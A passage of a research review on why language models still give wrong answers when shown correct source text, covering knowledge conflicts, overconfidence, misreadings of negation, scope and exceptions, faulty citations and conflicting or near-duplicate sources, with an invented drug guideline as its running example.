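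In one test, researchers told GPT-4o that someone had put a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, and asked how likely it was to be alive when the box was opened. In the original thought experiment, the cat starts out alive and its fate depends on a radioactive atom. GPT-4o correctly answered 0% to a short version of the question. When a longer version listed the other contents of the box, it answered 50%, although the list still said that the cat was dead. This is a single example, but this kind of error could persist even when a model is shown the correct source text.

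In another test, models were told to end a proverb with an unexpected word, such as "thoughts" after "actions speak louder than". Llama 2 7B succeeded 28.8% of the time and Mistral 7B 31.3%. The prompt included the required word, but as part of an instruction rather than as a fact in a source.

The closest test that showed a model a passage used Longpre and colleagues' swapped names. Llama 2 7B gave the swapped-in name 8.5% of the time, far less often than it accepted true corrections in Kortukov and colleagues' tests. But the passages were false and only exact matches counted, so the 8.5% figure is weak evidence about errors that remain after a model sees the correct text.

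A fairly simple direct test would be to train a model on data with known ratios of common to rare cases, show it an accurate sentence about the rare case, and check whether the remaining errors rise with the ratio. In the tarvolin example, that sentence would also contain the overshadowing answer, the general threshold of 95.

### Do models hold wrong answers more firmly than right ones?

Overshadowing explains how a model can come to hold a wrong answer as firmly as a right one. In *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) reported that capable models hold wrong answers even more firmly than right ones. They compared this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill at something overestimate their ability.

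They first asked eight models questions without any passages. They then gave a model three correct passages if its answer was wrong, or three false ones written by ChatGPT if it was right. They calculated the same memorization ratio as Longpre and colleagues, which is higher when a model relies more on memory. The table shows results for four of the models.

| Model | Natural Questions, right memory | Natural Questions, wrong memory | TriviaQA, right memory | TriviaQA, wrong memory |
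| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | 9.8% | 2.8% | 17.9% | 8.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 13.1% | 12.9% | 19.1% | 17.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 8.5% | 17.5% | 16.2% | 18.4% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 18.1% | 50.7% | 19.6% | 39.4% |

The evidence for this claim comes mostly from ChatGPT. Across the eight models and two question sets, wrong memories had the higher ratio in only five of 16 comparisons. Three of those five were on models other than ChatGPT, with gaps of under ten points.

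The grading may partly explain ChatGPT's result. Without passages, its answers on Natural Questions contained on average 59.8% of the words in the answer key, but only 25.8% of the answers matched the key exactly, because it wrote longer answers. If Jin and colleagues used exact matching to sort the answers, they would have marked many correct ones as wrong and counted them as retained mistakes, as happened in Kortukov and colleagues' rerun with exact matching. On this question set, ChatGPT and Llama 2 13B had the largest gaps between word overlap and exact matches of the eight models, and were the only two that appeared to hold wrong answers more firmly.

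Kortukov and colleagues compared answers by meaning in their main results and found a memorization ratio of only about 4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also used other question sets and a different number of passages, but those differences alone probably don't explain a drop from 51% or 39% to 4%.

Jeripity Venkata found the opposite pattern in his three-regime study, where models gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones. The difference was significant only for Llama 4 Maverick. It was in the same direction for the other four models, but smaller than five percentage points. Three of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, accepted the document more than 93% of the time whether their own answer was right or wrong, which left little room for a difference.

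Jin and colleagues gave correct passages to models with wrong memories, which is the situation that matters for residual errors. But their comparison also changed the kind of text, because models with right memories got passages that ChatGPT had written to support a false answer, and these may have been more direct than real ones. Jeripity Venkata's comparison is fairer because he used the same kind of sentence throughout. However, his sentences were all false, so a model that started with a wrong answer could only swap it for another wrong one.

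The fame of the subjects could also explain his result. Models are more likely to be right about famous subjects, and they hold their answers about them more firmly. He did not control for fame when comparing right and wrong answers, so being right may have no effect of its own on how firmly a model holds an answer.

No experiment can fully remove the difficulty, because any passage that contradicts a right answer must be false. A better design would give models with wrong memories both true and false passages, written in the same style, and compare groups of facts that are equally well known. Until someone does this, the evidence doesn't support a general rule that models hold wrong answers more firmly than right ones.

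### Certain and wrong

The range given earlier for high-certainty errors, 9% to 43%, comes from *HACK*. The researchers asked three small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each question six times. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were correct. They then added different text before the same question, such as an instruction to be truthful or a chatty request for help.

The new wording caused the models to get 4% to 14% of the known facts wrong. For example, Llama 3.1 8B could correctly name the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". To check that the models still contained the knowledge, the researchers adjusted the models' internal numbers towards the pattern seen in correct answers. This fixed 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts, but only 5% to 7% of those on facts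 the models had never answered correctly.

Certainty was measured in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely first tokens, and how much the meaning varied across repeated answers. The cut-off for each measure was the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The range gives the share of errors on known facts that counted as certain under these cut-offs.

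With the everyday prompts used for this test, models gave wrong answers on at most about 11% of the facts they knew, so high-certainty errors probably affected no more than about 5% of known facts. These errors recurred across prompts more often than chance would predict. On Natural Questions, the sets of high-certainty errors from two different prompts overlapped by 13% to 41%, compared with 4% to 14% for random selections of errors.

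Training a model to follow instructions seems to make its certainty a less reliable sign that its answer is correct. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, by the same research group, found that about 20% of Mistral's errors on known facts had a probability of 0.5 or more. For the instruction-trained version, about 20% had a probability of 0.9 or more.

Both studies start with facts that the model gets right, so they exclude wrong answers that the model has learned and gives every time. Those are the cases that matter most for retained answers, and *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* explicitly leaves them to future work. The models also answered without a source passage. The results do show that a model can have the right answer in its weights and still give a wrong one with high probability. The same may be true when the right answer is in the context.

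*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls an error a "semantic illusion" if the model can answer the same question correctly in another form, and a "confabulation" if the model stays wrong however we change the prompt. The paper suggests that confabulations come from missing or inaccessible memories. An overshadowed fact could produce either kind of error, depending on whether any wording gets the model to use the condition it neglected.

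*Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) covers the firmly learned mistakes that the other two studies exclude. It defines a delusion as a wrong answer that the model gives with unusually high confidence, and describes delusions as persisting despite counterevidence. That persistence fits the earlier odds calculation, in which a stronger memory needs stronger evidence to overturn it. But because the definition is based only on confidence, it doesn't distinguish mistakes caused by overshadowing, an outdated source or a common misconception.

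### Why models rarely say "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues argue that the way researchers grade models encourages confident guesses. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so guessing never scores worse than "I don't know", however small $p$ is. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

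They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated level $t$, and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Guessing then pays only when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad \text{which means } p > t$$

Suppose a model has the tarvolin guideline in its context and gives 105 a probability of 60% and the outdated value of 100 a probability of 40%. Under ordinary grading, stating 105 without hedging earns an average of 0.6 points. With $t = 0.9$, a wrong answer loses nine points, so stating 105 would earn an average of $0.6 - 0.4 \times 9 = -3$ points, and "I don't know" would be the better answer.

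Answering 100 would not be the best choice under either system. The grading argument can explain why a model states a doubtful answer without hedging, but not why the outdated value would have the higher probability when the passage gives the new one. If anything, ordinary grading rewards a model for using a gold passage, because a correct answer earns the point.

The argument is also a proof about the best strategy for a test, not an experiment showing that different grading produces fewer errors. It applies to models only to the extent that developers train them to do well on such tests. OpenAI's published results for GPT-4 provide some indirect support. The model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards preferred answers, but matched it less closely afterwards.

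Kalai and colleagues also describe an error that has little to do with admitting doubt. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered two or three, although the word was in the question. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in steps, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. The researchers attribute the difference partly to models receiving the word as a few multi-letter tokens rather than as separate letters.

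## How can a model misread a sentence it can quote?

A model can quote a sentence just by copying its words, but to answer a question with it, the model must also work out what the words mean, whom they cover and whether an exception applies. It can go wrong at any of these steps. In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to judge flaws in clinical trials and quote the evidence for their judgements. Even when a model's quotation closely matched the one human experts had chosen, its judgement was wrong 19% to 40% of the time, depending on the model.

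### From quotation to conclusion

In the invented guideline, adults should start tarvolin when their haemoglobin falls below 95 g/L, or below 105 g/L if they are on dialysis. If a doctor asks about an adult on dialysis whose haemoglobin is 100 g/L, the right answer is to start the drug. The table lists the steps from quoting the guideline to reaching a conclusion, with an example of an error at each step. Some examples use a slightly different patient.

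| Step | Example of an error |
| --- | --- |
| Find the sentence | The model quotes a nearby sentence about when to stop tarvolin and uses that threshold. |
| Resolve its terms | It reads "start below 105 g/L" as a target and advises keeping haemoglobin at 105 g/L. |
| Fix its scope | It applies the 105 g/L threshold to a ten-year-old on dialysis, although the sentence covers only adults. |
| Apply exceptions and negation | It uses 95 g/L for the adult on dialysis and advises waiting, or uses 105 g/L for a patient who is *not* on dialysis. |
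| Convert units | It converts 105 g/L to 1.05 g/dL instead of 10.5 g/dL. |
| Restate at the same strength | It turns "should start" into "may consider starting". |

A model can quote the right sentence perfectly and still make an error at any step after the first. Models don't necessarily work through these steps in order, but a correct answer depends on all of them. If a model got each step right 97% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all six right only $0.97^6 \approx 83\%$ of the time.

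Small models often fail at the units step, as the tests on company accounts showed. Researchers have recently studied scope, negation, exceptions and strength more closely.

### True, but about something else

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, tested whether models notice that a true statement doesn't apply to the question. They wrote 959 multiple-choice questions, each with an "insufficient information" option and three short passages. For a question about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, for example, the passages would be:

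- a gold passage with the correct figure for that date
- an out-of-scope passage with the correct figure for 1 January 2016
- a false passage that gives the 2016 figure as the one for 2015

The last two passages support the same wrong answer. The researchers tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and counted only the questions each model had answered correctly without a passage. With the out-of-scope passage alone, the models switched to its answer 29.3% of the time on average. OLMo 2 13B did so 72.8% of the time, while the other five models averaged 20.6%. The false passage alone misled the six models 75.4% of the time.

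Out-of-scope passages about a different person or thing with the same name were the most misleading, with a rate of 73.6%. The lowest rate was 7.6%, for one of the sets of questions about places. The question sets also differed in source and wording, so the kind of mismatch may not explain the whole gap.

For a sample of 200 questions, the researchers also asked the models whether each passage applied to the question. The models recognized only 62.4% of the out-of-scope passages, although every passage stated its date, place or subject. Even when a model recognized that a passage was out of scope, it chose that passage's answer 20.3% of the time. OLMo again accounts for much of this, with a rate of 62.3%, while the other five models ranged from 6.9% to 18.8%. The models judged the passages and answered the questions in separate requests, so we don't know whether they noticed the mismatch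 while answering.

After the gold passage was added, so that both true passages were in the context, the models chose the out-of-scope answer only 0.9% of the time. They still followed the false passage 21.0% of the time when the gold passage was present. A mismatch of scope therefore rarely caused a residual error in this test. But each fact had its own clearly labeled passage, whereas the tarvolin sentence gives both thresholds and distinguishes them by only a few words. The models also had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, so larger models that reason may do better.

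An instruction to use only applicable passages, and otherwise to choose "insufficient information", roughly halved the errors when the prompt contained only out-of-scope passages. It also lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3% when the prompt contained only the gold passage.

### When "not" has too little effect

Models can misread negation even in a very short sentence. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly and inserted "not" or a similar expression. A model that had correctly named Madrid as Spain's capital might then get the question "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any other city would be correct, but models often answered "Madrid" again.

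The eight models repeated their original answer in 37.4% to 71.1% of cases. The rate was 52.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 39.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, so the problem is not confined to old or small models. The open models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

The researchers traced the cause inside four open models. Negation weakened the attention heads that retrieve the original answer and strengthened neurons that promote a favoured alternative, such as "Paris". When the original answer had strong support, these changes were sometimes too small to overturn it. As with the conflict between memory and passage described earlier, the correct answer can gain support and still not be chosen. In Gemma 3 12B, subtracting the average internal change that negation produced restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

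The study put the negation in the question rather than in a source passage, and the questions were odd, since people seldom ask for a city that is not Spain's capital. A guideline that says "do not start tarvolin during an infection" is a more ordinary sentence, so we can't assume that a model would misread it at the same rate. Still, the study shows that a model can answer as if a negative in its input were absent.

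### Exceptions and incomplete lists

Exceptions require a different kind of reasoning, because a general rule holds until another fact overrides it. Under the general rule, an adult with chronic kidney disease and a haemoglobin of 100 g/L should not start tarvolin, but she should if we then learn that she is on dialysis.

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested this kind of revision with 900 generated conversations. These used invented words such as "Kitylu", so the models could not rely on facts from training. Each conversation began with some general rules and then revealed one fact at a time. After each fact, the model had to indicate whether a conclusion still held. In the part about default rules, which hold unless an exception defeats them, it then had to indicate whether the fact had strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect.

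Several models affirmed a conclusion and then correctly labelled the latest fact as weakening it. The table covers default-rule cases where the model had accepted the conclusion and the next fact defeated it.

| Model | Labelled the fact as weakening | Withdrew the conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 95.4% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.1% | 14.9% |

Sadhu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to act on something the model has recognized, which may be too strong. When they asked for the label before the conclusion, correct labels fell from 97.0% to 26.4% for Gemma 4 31B and from 80.3% to 41.4% for Qwen3 32B. The models seem to label well only after they have given a conclusion, which suggests they don't have a stable judgement that they then ignore. Also, in ordinary English a fact can "weaken" a conclusion without overturning it, so a model might give both answers without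 contradicting itself. In this test, however, the rules meant that a weakening fact defeated the conclusion.

Performance also depended on the kind of rule. GPT-5-mini withdrew the conclusion in 99.7% of cases when the exception concerned a property inherited through a hierarchy of categories, as when penguins are birds but cannot fly. On default rules, Qwen3 32B without extended reasoning handled supporting facts 67 percentage points better than defeating ones. Extended reasoning reduced that gap to less than one point.

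Sometimes the answer depends on an exception that the passage does not mention. Suppose a passage lists warnings about tarvolin but doesn't mention pregnancy. The passage supports the answer "there is no pregnancy warning" only if the list is complete and would include warnings about pregnancy. In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,500 pairs of examples. The examples in each pair had the same question and listed facts, but only one came from a complete source that covered the question.

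The three models tested, Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4 12B, often treated partial lists as complete. When only the type of source implied whether a list was complete, they correctly answered "no" for 82% to 100% of complete lists, depending on the model and prompt. They correctly answered "unknown" for only 0% to 28% of partial lists. In one version of the test, the models had to state the scope of the question, the coverage of the evidence and their final judgement. Their first mistake was most often in stating the coverage.

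Min and colleagues also used real drug labels. When the context held only one complete subsection of the warnings, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly answered "unknown" 41.2% of the time with a plain prompt. It always did so when the prompt explained the rule and asked it to reason step by step.

### Summaries that claim too much

A summary can use the right source and still make its findings sound broader or firmer. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three kinds of broad conclusion, which we can illustrate with an invented trial that found "tarvolin reduced transfusions in 62% of the patients studied":

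- A generic statement drops the quantity, as in "tarvolin reduces transfusions".
- A present-tense statement turns a past result into a continuing one, as in "tarvolin reduces transfusions in 62% of patients".
- A recommendation turns a finding into advice, as in "doctors should prescribe tarvolin".

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts. When the prompt told the model to avoid inaccuracies, the number of summaries with a broad conclusion rose to 80. Across the models tested with different prompts, asking for accuracy raised the odds of a broad conclusion by a factor of about 1.9.

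Summaries from six of the ten models had significantly higher odds of a broad conclusion than the original abstracts. Those from the three Claude models and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not. For 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with ones that experts had written for a medical journal's digest. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of a broad conclusion.

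The researchers compared each summary only with the wording of its source, so they counted a change from "reduced" to "reduces" even if the evidence justified it. Their figures are therefore not rates of false statements. Still, someone who asks for a summary of one trial may reasonably expect it to keep the trial's limits. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so the rates may differ for current ones, but GPT-5.4's mistakes about European heart guidelines show that errors of strength have not disappeared.

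### Citations that point to the wrong place

Models can also cite the wrong part of a document. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on questions about PDFs that averaged 41 pages. For each answer, a model had to draw a box around the paragraph, table or figure that supported it.

The benchmark has 1,897 questions about 711 documents. Other models generated the questions and identified the crucial evidence by hiding one element at a time and checking whether a strong model could no longer answer. An answer passed the main test only if a judging model gave it at least four points out of five and its citation qualified. A citation qualified if the judge gave it at least four points for relevance or if its boxes matched at least 60% of the crucial evidence.

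| Model | Answer quality, out of 100 | Passed on answer and citation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5% |

Many of GPT-5.4's answers were right but had a bad citation, though the 28-point gap doesn't measure their share because the two columns use different scales. The Gemini 3 models found the right page in more than 87% of cases and Qwen3-VL-235B in just under 58%, according to The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers but point to the wrong*.

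Ma and colleagues found that citing the wrong page or element explained 35% to 52% of failures, while drawing boxes slightly out of place explained only 1% to 5%. Most of the rest were wrong answers.

Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, found that the output format affects how often models give proper evidence for correct answers. On 719 questions, they had six open models quote their evidence in words instead of giving coordinates, and a separate search tool located each quotation on the page. Among correct answers, the share without proper evidence fell from 82–97% to 39–65%. Many of the models could therefore quote evidence that they could not locate with coordinates. A model that is bad at coordinates may land on the wrong paragraph or page, so a wrong location doesn't prove that it read the wrong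 text.

Even when the models provided quotations, a large share of their correct answers lacked proper evidence. Liu and colleagues found that the main remaining problem was evidence the models never quoted. Their search tool also matched every quotation, including any the model had made up, to some part of the document.

CiteVQA mostly tests whether readers can check a model's answer, because a correct answer with a wrong citation is not a residual error. But whether a model finds the evidence also affects its answer. When Ma and colleagues kept only the pages containing the evidence, four open models' answer scores rose by 2 to 5 points. In questions with several documents, keeping only the relevant document raised the scores by 5 to 13 points.

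### Judging a clinical trial

The test by Huang and colleagues combines many of the steps between quoting a source and reaching a conclusion. It concerns risk of bias, the chance that flaws in a trial's design or conduct have distorted its results. Reviewers follow published rules from Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence.

Under the older rules, reviewers select sentences from the trial report to justify each judgement. The researchers used 1,048 such judgements from 659 trials, and counted a model's quotation as a good match if its overlap score with the reviewers' sentences was at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. When the quotation was a good match, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the wrong judgement 18.6% of the time, GPT-5.1 26.7% and Baichuan M2, a medical model, 40.1%. These rates are close to a direct measure of how often a model misreads evidence it can quote,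 although expert reviewers can also disagree about what a sentence implies.

The opposite was also common. In 32% to 48% of all answers, a model gave the right judgement but its quotation scored below 0.8. The researchers call these "blind guesses", but the model may have quoted a different useful sentence. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate was about 46% with the 0.8 cut-off and 3.1% with a cut-off of 0.1.

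Under the newer rules, reviewers answer factual questions about the trial, use the answers to rate five areas of possible bias, and combine the ratings into an overall judgement. The researchers checked whether each model's ratings followed from its own answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly decided which conditional questions to answer or skip 98.9% of the time, but only 45.1% of its assessments were consistent from beginning to end.

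Most of that fall comes from the five ratings. Gemini's rates of consistency for them were 95.1%, 58.5%, 87.9%, 97.5% and 99.1%. If errors in the five areas were independent, the chance that all five ratings were consistent would be

$$0.951 \times 0.585 \times 0.879 \times 0.975 \times 0.991 \approx 47\%$$

The observed figure was 46.8%. Small errors accumulate, but one difficult area causes most of the shortfall. Without it, the product would be about 81%. These figures measure whether the model followed the rules, not whether its ratings matched the experts'.

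In a further experiment, the researchers gave a model only the sentences that experts had selected. Its accuracy was 61.38%, 2.84 points lower than with a wider retrieved context. They suggest that the selected sentences may leave out background needed for the judgement. They warn that the comparison used one model and a single run, and describe the result as "diagnostic rather than causal". A difference this small might not recur, but it raises the possibility that some sentences researchers treat as gold-standard evidence are not enough by themselves.

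### When the sentence is not enough

An apparent misreading may come from the source or the question. A specialist sentence often depends on a definition, heading or table label elsewhere in the document, and may be ambiguous without it.

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) gives an example. In 2025, American guidelines lowered the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease at which people with mildly high blood pressure should start drug treatment, from 10% to 7.5%. They also replaced the calculator that doctors use to estimate that risk. The sentence "treat at a ten-year risk of 7.5%" is therefore incomplete unless it names the calculator, because the same patient could get different results from the two.

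Recommendations also vary by country. For people aged 40 to 75 with type 2 diabetes, American guidelines recommend cholesterol-lowering statins whatever their calculated risk. An international guide that draws on British advice recommends offering them routinely at a ten-year risk of 10% or more, using another calculator. If someone copies either recommendation without its heading, a model may be unable to tell which country's patients it covers.

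Cutting up a document can also remove the label that shows how strong a recommendation is. Masimov and colleagues note that the class and evidence labels in guideline tables are easy to separate from their context. A model that receives the advice without its label can't reliably restate it at the right strength.

Generics are vague even in the source text. "Statins reduce cardiovascular events", an example from *Generics in science communication*, doesn't specify how many patients benefit. A grader who insists on one interpretation may mark a defensible answer as wrong.

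The tarvolin sentence itself leaves unclear whether to measure haemoglobin before or after a dialysis session, which matters because removing fluid can change the reading. It also leaves unclear whether "on dialysis" includes someone who needs it for only a week. If the answers are in another section of the guideline, the sentence is not a gold passage for a question that depends on them.

Insufficient excerpts can't explain all the failures. The MisleadQA passages stated their dates, places and subjects, and when pairs of human annotators checked 150 items, both approved 149 of them. DERELAB supplied every rule the models needed and calculated the correct answer from those rules. For real specialist documents, researchers could test this by giving several experts the same excerpt as the model. If the experts can't agree on an answer, the excerpt is probably insufficient. If they agree and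 the model gives a different answer, the model has probably misread it.

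## Why do several sources together not always settle the matter?

More sources help when they are accurate, they don't all depend on the same original, and the model reads them properly. Searches often return messier results, such as a mix of right and wrong pages or several editions of one document. Some errors also come from how a model reads, so it can misread five sources as easily as one.

### A hundred passages

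The strongest evidence for adding sources comes from *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, which repeated Longpre and colleagues' name-swapping test with up to 100 passages per question. The researchers altered every passage and retrained their model, a version of T5, for each number of passages. The table shows the memorization ratio, which is higher when a model relies more on memory.

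| Passages in training and testing | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14.1% | 34.8% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 16.9% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 14.5% |
| 100 | 3.6% | 8.5% |

The model rarely fell back on memory when it had many agreeing passages, but most of the change came from training. On Natural Questions, when a model trained with 100 passages was shown only one, the original answer made up just 1.5% of the answers that matched either the original or the swapped-in one. Its training passages had contained the answer 89% of the time, compared with 49% for the model trained with single passages, so it had probably learned to rely on the text. With 100 passages, the model gave the original answer 2.4% of the time and the swapped-in one 64.5% of the time. About a third of its answers matched neither, and the ratio leaves those out.

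The model's memory influenced its answers much more when the passages disagreed. When the researchers changed the answer in a random half of the passages that contained it, the model gave its original answer 52% of the time and the new one 25% of the time.

The model also relied on only a few of the passages. On average, about 17 of the 100 contained the answer. The researchers changed the answer in these passages but left alone the three passages, out of all 100, that the model attended to most. The model still gave the original answer 69% of the time and the new one 12% of the time.

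### When the model can pick a side

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, tested this choice on eight chat models. They asked each model a question and had it write a passage supporting its answer. ChatGPT then wrote an equally fluent passage supporting a different answer. The models mostly accepted the opposing passage when it was the only one they saw. The table shows the memorization ratio for different mixtures of documents, some of which came from Wikipedia.

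| Documents for and against the remembered answer | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 for, 2 against | 3.7% | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| 1 for, 2 against | 30.0% | 50.3% | 34.6% |
| 1 for, 1 against | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| 2 for, 2 against | 63.3% | 75.4% | 65.1% |

When both documents contradicted its remembered answer, ChatGPT followed them about 96% of the time. But when one document supported its remembered answer and two contradicted it, GPT-4 kept that answer half the time.

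Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but it may partly be that the models favored their own writing. Each model had written the passage that supported its own answer, while ChatGPT had written the opposing one. Only ChatGPT had therefore written both of its passages, and with one document on each side, it had the lowest ratio of all eight models.

The order of the documents also affected some models' answers. Llama 2 7B kept its remembered answer 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came second, while GPT-4's rate barely changed.

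The length of the opposing passage also mattered. When the researchers cut it to just its answer, ChatGPT's acceptance of that answer fell from 56.7% to 18.8%. Shortening the supporting passage similarly made almost no difference. This is worrying for specialist questions, because a correction in a guideline may be a single line, while a web page may repeat the old advice with a long explanation.

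A single document can still mislead newer models. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions that all five could answer from memory. When given one false document, the models mostly adopted its answer, except on the strange claims in *FaithEval*. They mentioned the conflict between the document and their remembered answer in only about a third of their responses. Every model was much more likely to keep the right answer when it mentioned the conflict.

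A second source might help expose a false one, but ordinary searches often return pages that disagree. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024), Liu, Ning and colleagues had people read up to ten Google results for each of about 1,500 unambiguous questions. For about a quarter of the questions, the results supported more than one answer. People most often settled these conflicts by choosing the most common answer, but at least half of the results supported the same answer in only 29% of them.

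### Right and wrong health pages

*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) tested models on real web pages that disagree about medical treatments. Its 920 test cases cover 81 yes-or-no questions, such as whether coffee can help you lose weight. Each case pairs a page that reaches the right conclusion with one that reaches the wrong conclusion, and no page appears twice. The pages average 2,347 words, and the longest has more than 30,000.

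The researchers used five prompts, one with no page and four with different combinations of pages. The table shows accuracy for five of the eight models.

| Model | No page | Correct page | Incorrect page | Correct, then incorrect | Incorrect, then correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
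| Meditron3-8B | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3% | 76.7% | 54.7% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% |

Given only the correct page, GPT-4o kept at most 11% of its initial errors, by the formula used earlier for European law. Adding an incorrect page after the correct one lowered its score by only 3 points, but putting the incorrect page first lowered it by 16. The effect of order varied by model. Meditron3-8B did equally well either way, and Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better with the correct page last.

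Llama 3.1 8B did worse with the correct page than with no page. It scored below the 73.5% that a model would get by answering "no" every time. With the page, it corrected some of its mistakes, but in 15.3% of all cases it gave a wrong answer where it had answered correctly from memory.

Llama also kept 66.5% of its initial errors, far more than the few per cent of retained answers that Kortukov and colleagues found. The yes-or-no format explains part of the gap, because it doesn't allow a third answer. Meditron3-8B is the same Llama model with further medical training, and it kept only 38.3%, so Llama's small size can't be the whole reason.

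These results have two limits. A page counts as "correct" if its conclusion is right, even if its reasons are poor. The correct page in the coffee example only states that green coffee "is also known to be useful for weight loss". The prompts also included an instruction to answer from the pages, but none on how to choose between two that disagreed.

A careful person would look at who published each page, but Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) found in *The SMeL Test* that no model they tested could consistently ignore untrustworthy sources in its context.

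### Nearly identical records

Several accurate sources can also cause errors if they look alike. A government department's accounts for two different years may have the same headings and almost the same wording. A model can then take a figure from the wrong year, which is an error of scope.

Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, gave models 300 records and asked for a value from one of them. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 made no mistakes when the other records were unrelated filler. When all 300 followed the same template, accuracy fell to 88.9% for Claude and 96.7% for GPT-4.1, although only Claude's drop was statistically significant. Similar names did less harm, and both models scored at least 98% when the other records were about people with the same surname as the person in the target record.

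The researchers explain this as a competition for the model's attention. The right record has to beat its strongest rival, and more rivals mean a better chance that one of them wins. Suppose the right record has a probability $q$ of beating any one rival, and the contests are independent. The probability that it beats all $N$ of them is

$$q^N$$

Even if $q$ is 99.9%, this is only 74% for 300 rivals and 37% for 1,000.

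In a separate test, the researchers hid one fact and several similar false ones among sentences from a novel. GPT-4o found the right fact in all ten trials with 100 sentences, but in only eight of ten with 300. Both wrong answers came from the false sentences. Accuracy then stayed at 80% with 500 and 1,000 sentences, whereas the formula predicts that it would keep falling. Ten trials per length are too few to tell whether the formula is wrong.

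Documents that merely share a topic seem to do less damage. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) asked three models 270 questions about long documents and added either similar or random documents of about the same length. GPT-5 mini scored 76.3% with the right document alone, 74.8% with four random documents added and 70.7% with four similar ones. The effect was less consistent for the other two models. The researchers excluded near-duplicates, so the test doesn't cover successive editions of the same report.

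A study by the AI company Seekr comes closer to that situation. *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Seekr asked two older open models 80 questions about US Treasury accounts. Adding statements from other years lowered accuracy from 95.0% to 85.0% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 92.5% to 87.5% for Qwen2.5 72B. With only 80 questions, those drops amount to eight questions and four questions, respectively.

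Accuracy fell to 37.1% and 30.4% when the models had to rely on a search through all the statements. Most of that drop came from the search picking the wrong record, so those errors are not residual errors, which remain even after a model is shown the right text.

A single document that records its revisions can cause the same confusion. *Unable to Forget* (2025) gave models a series of updated values for the same item and asked for the latest. When the models were wrong, they tended to give an earlier value. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) tested 39 models on a similar task and found that more than 97% of wrong answers contained no sign of uncertainty.

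The competing figure may even be on the same line as the correct one. In *Show Your Work*, one question asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives over nine months. Qwen3.5-9B quoted the right line, which contained four figures, but answered −$2,874 million. The correct figure, $3,145 million, was in another column.

### Counting copied sources

Suppose five websites give 100 g/L as the tarvolin threshold for patients on dialysis. If they all copied it from the old guideline, they provide no more evidence than the old guideline alone. Sources are often only partly dependent, for example because their authors read some of the same studies.

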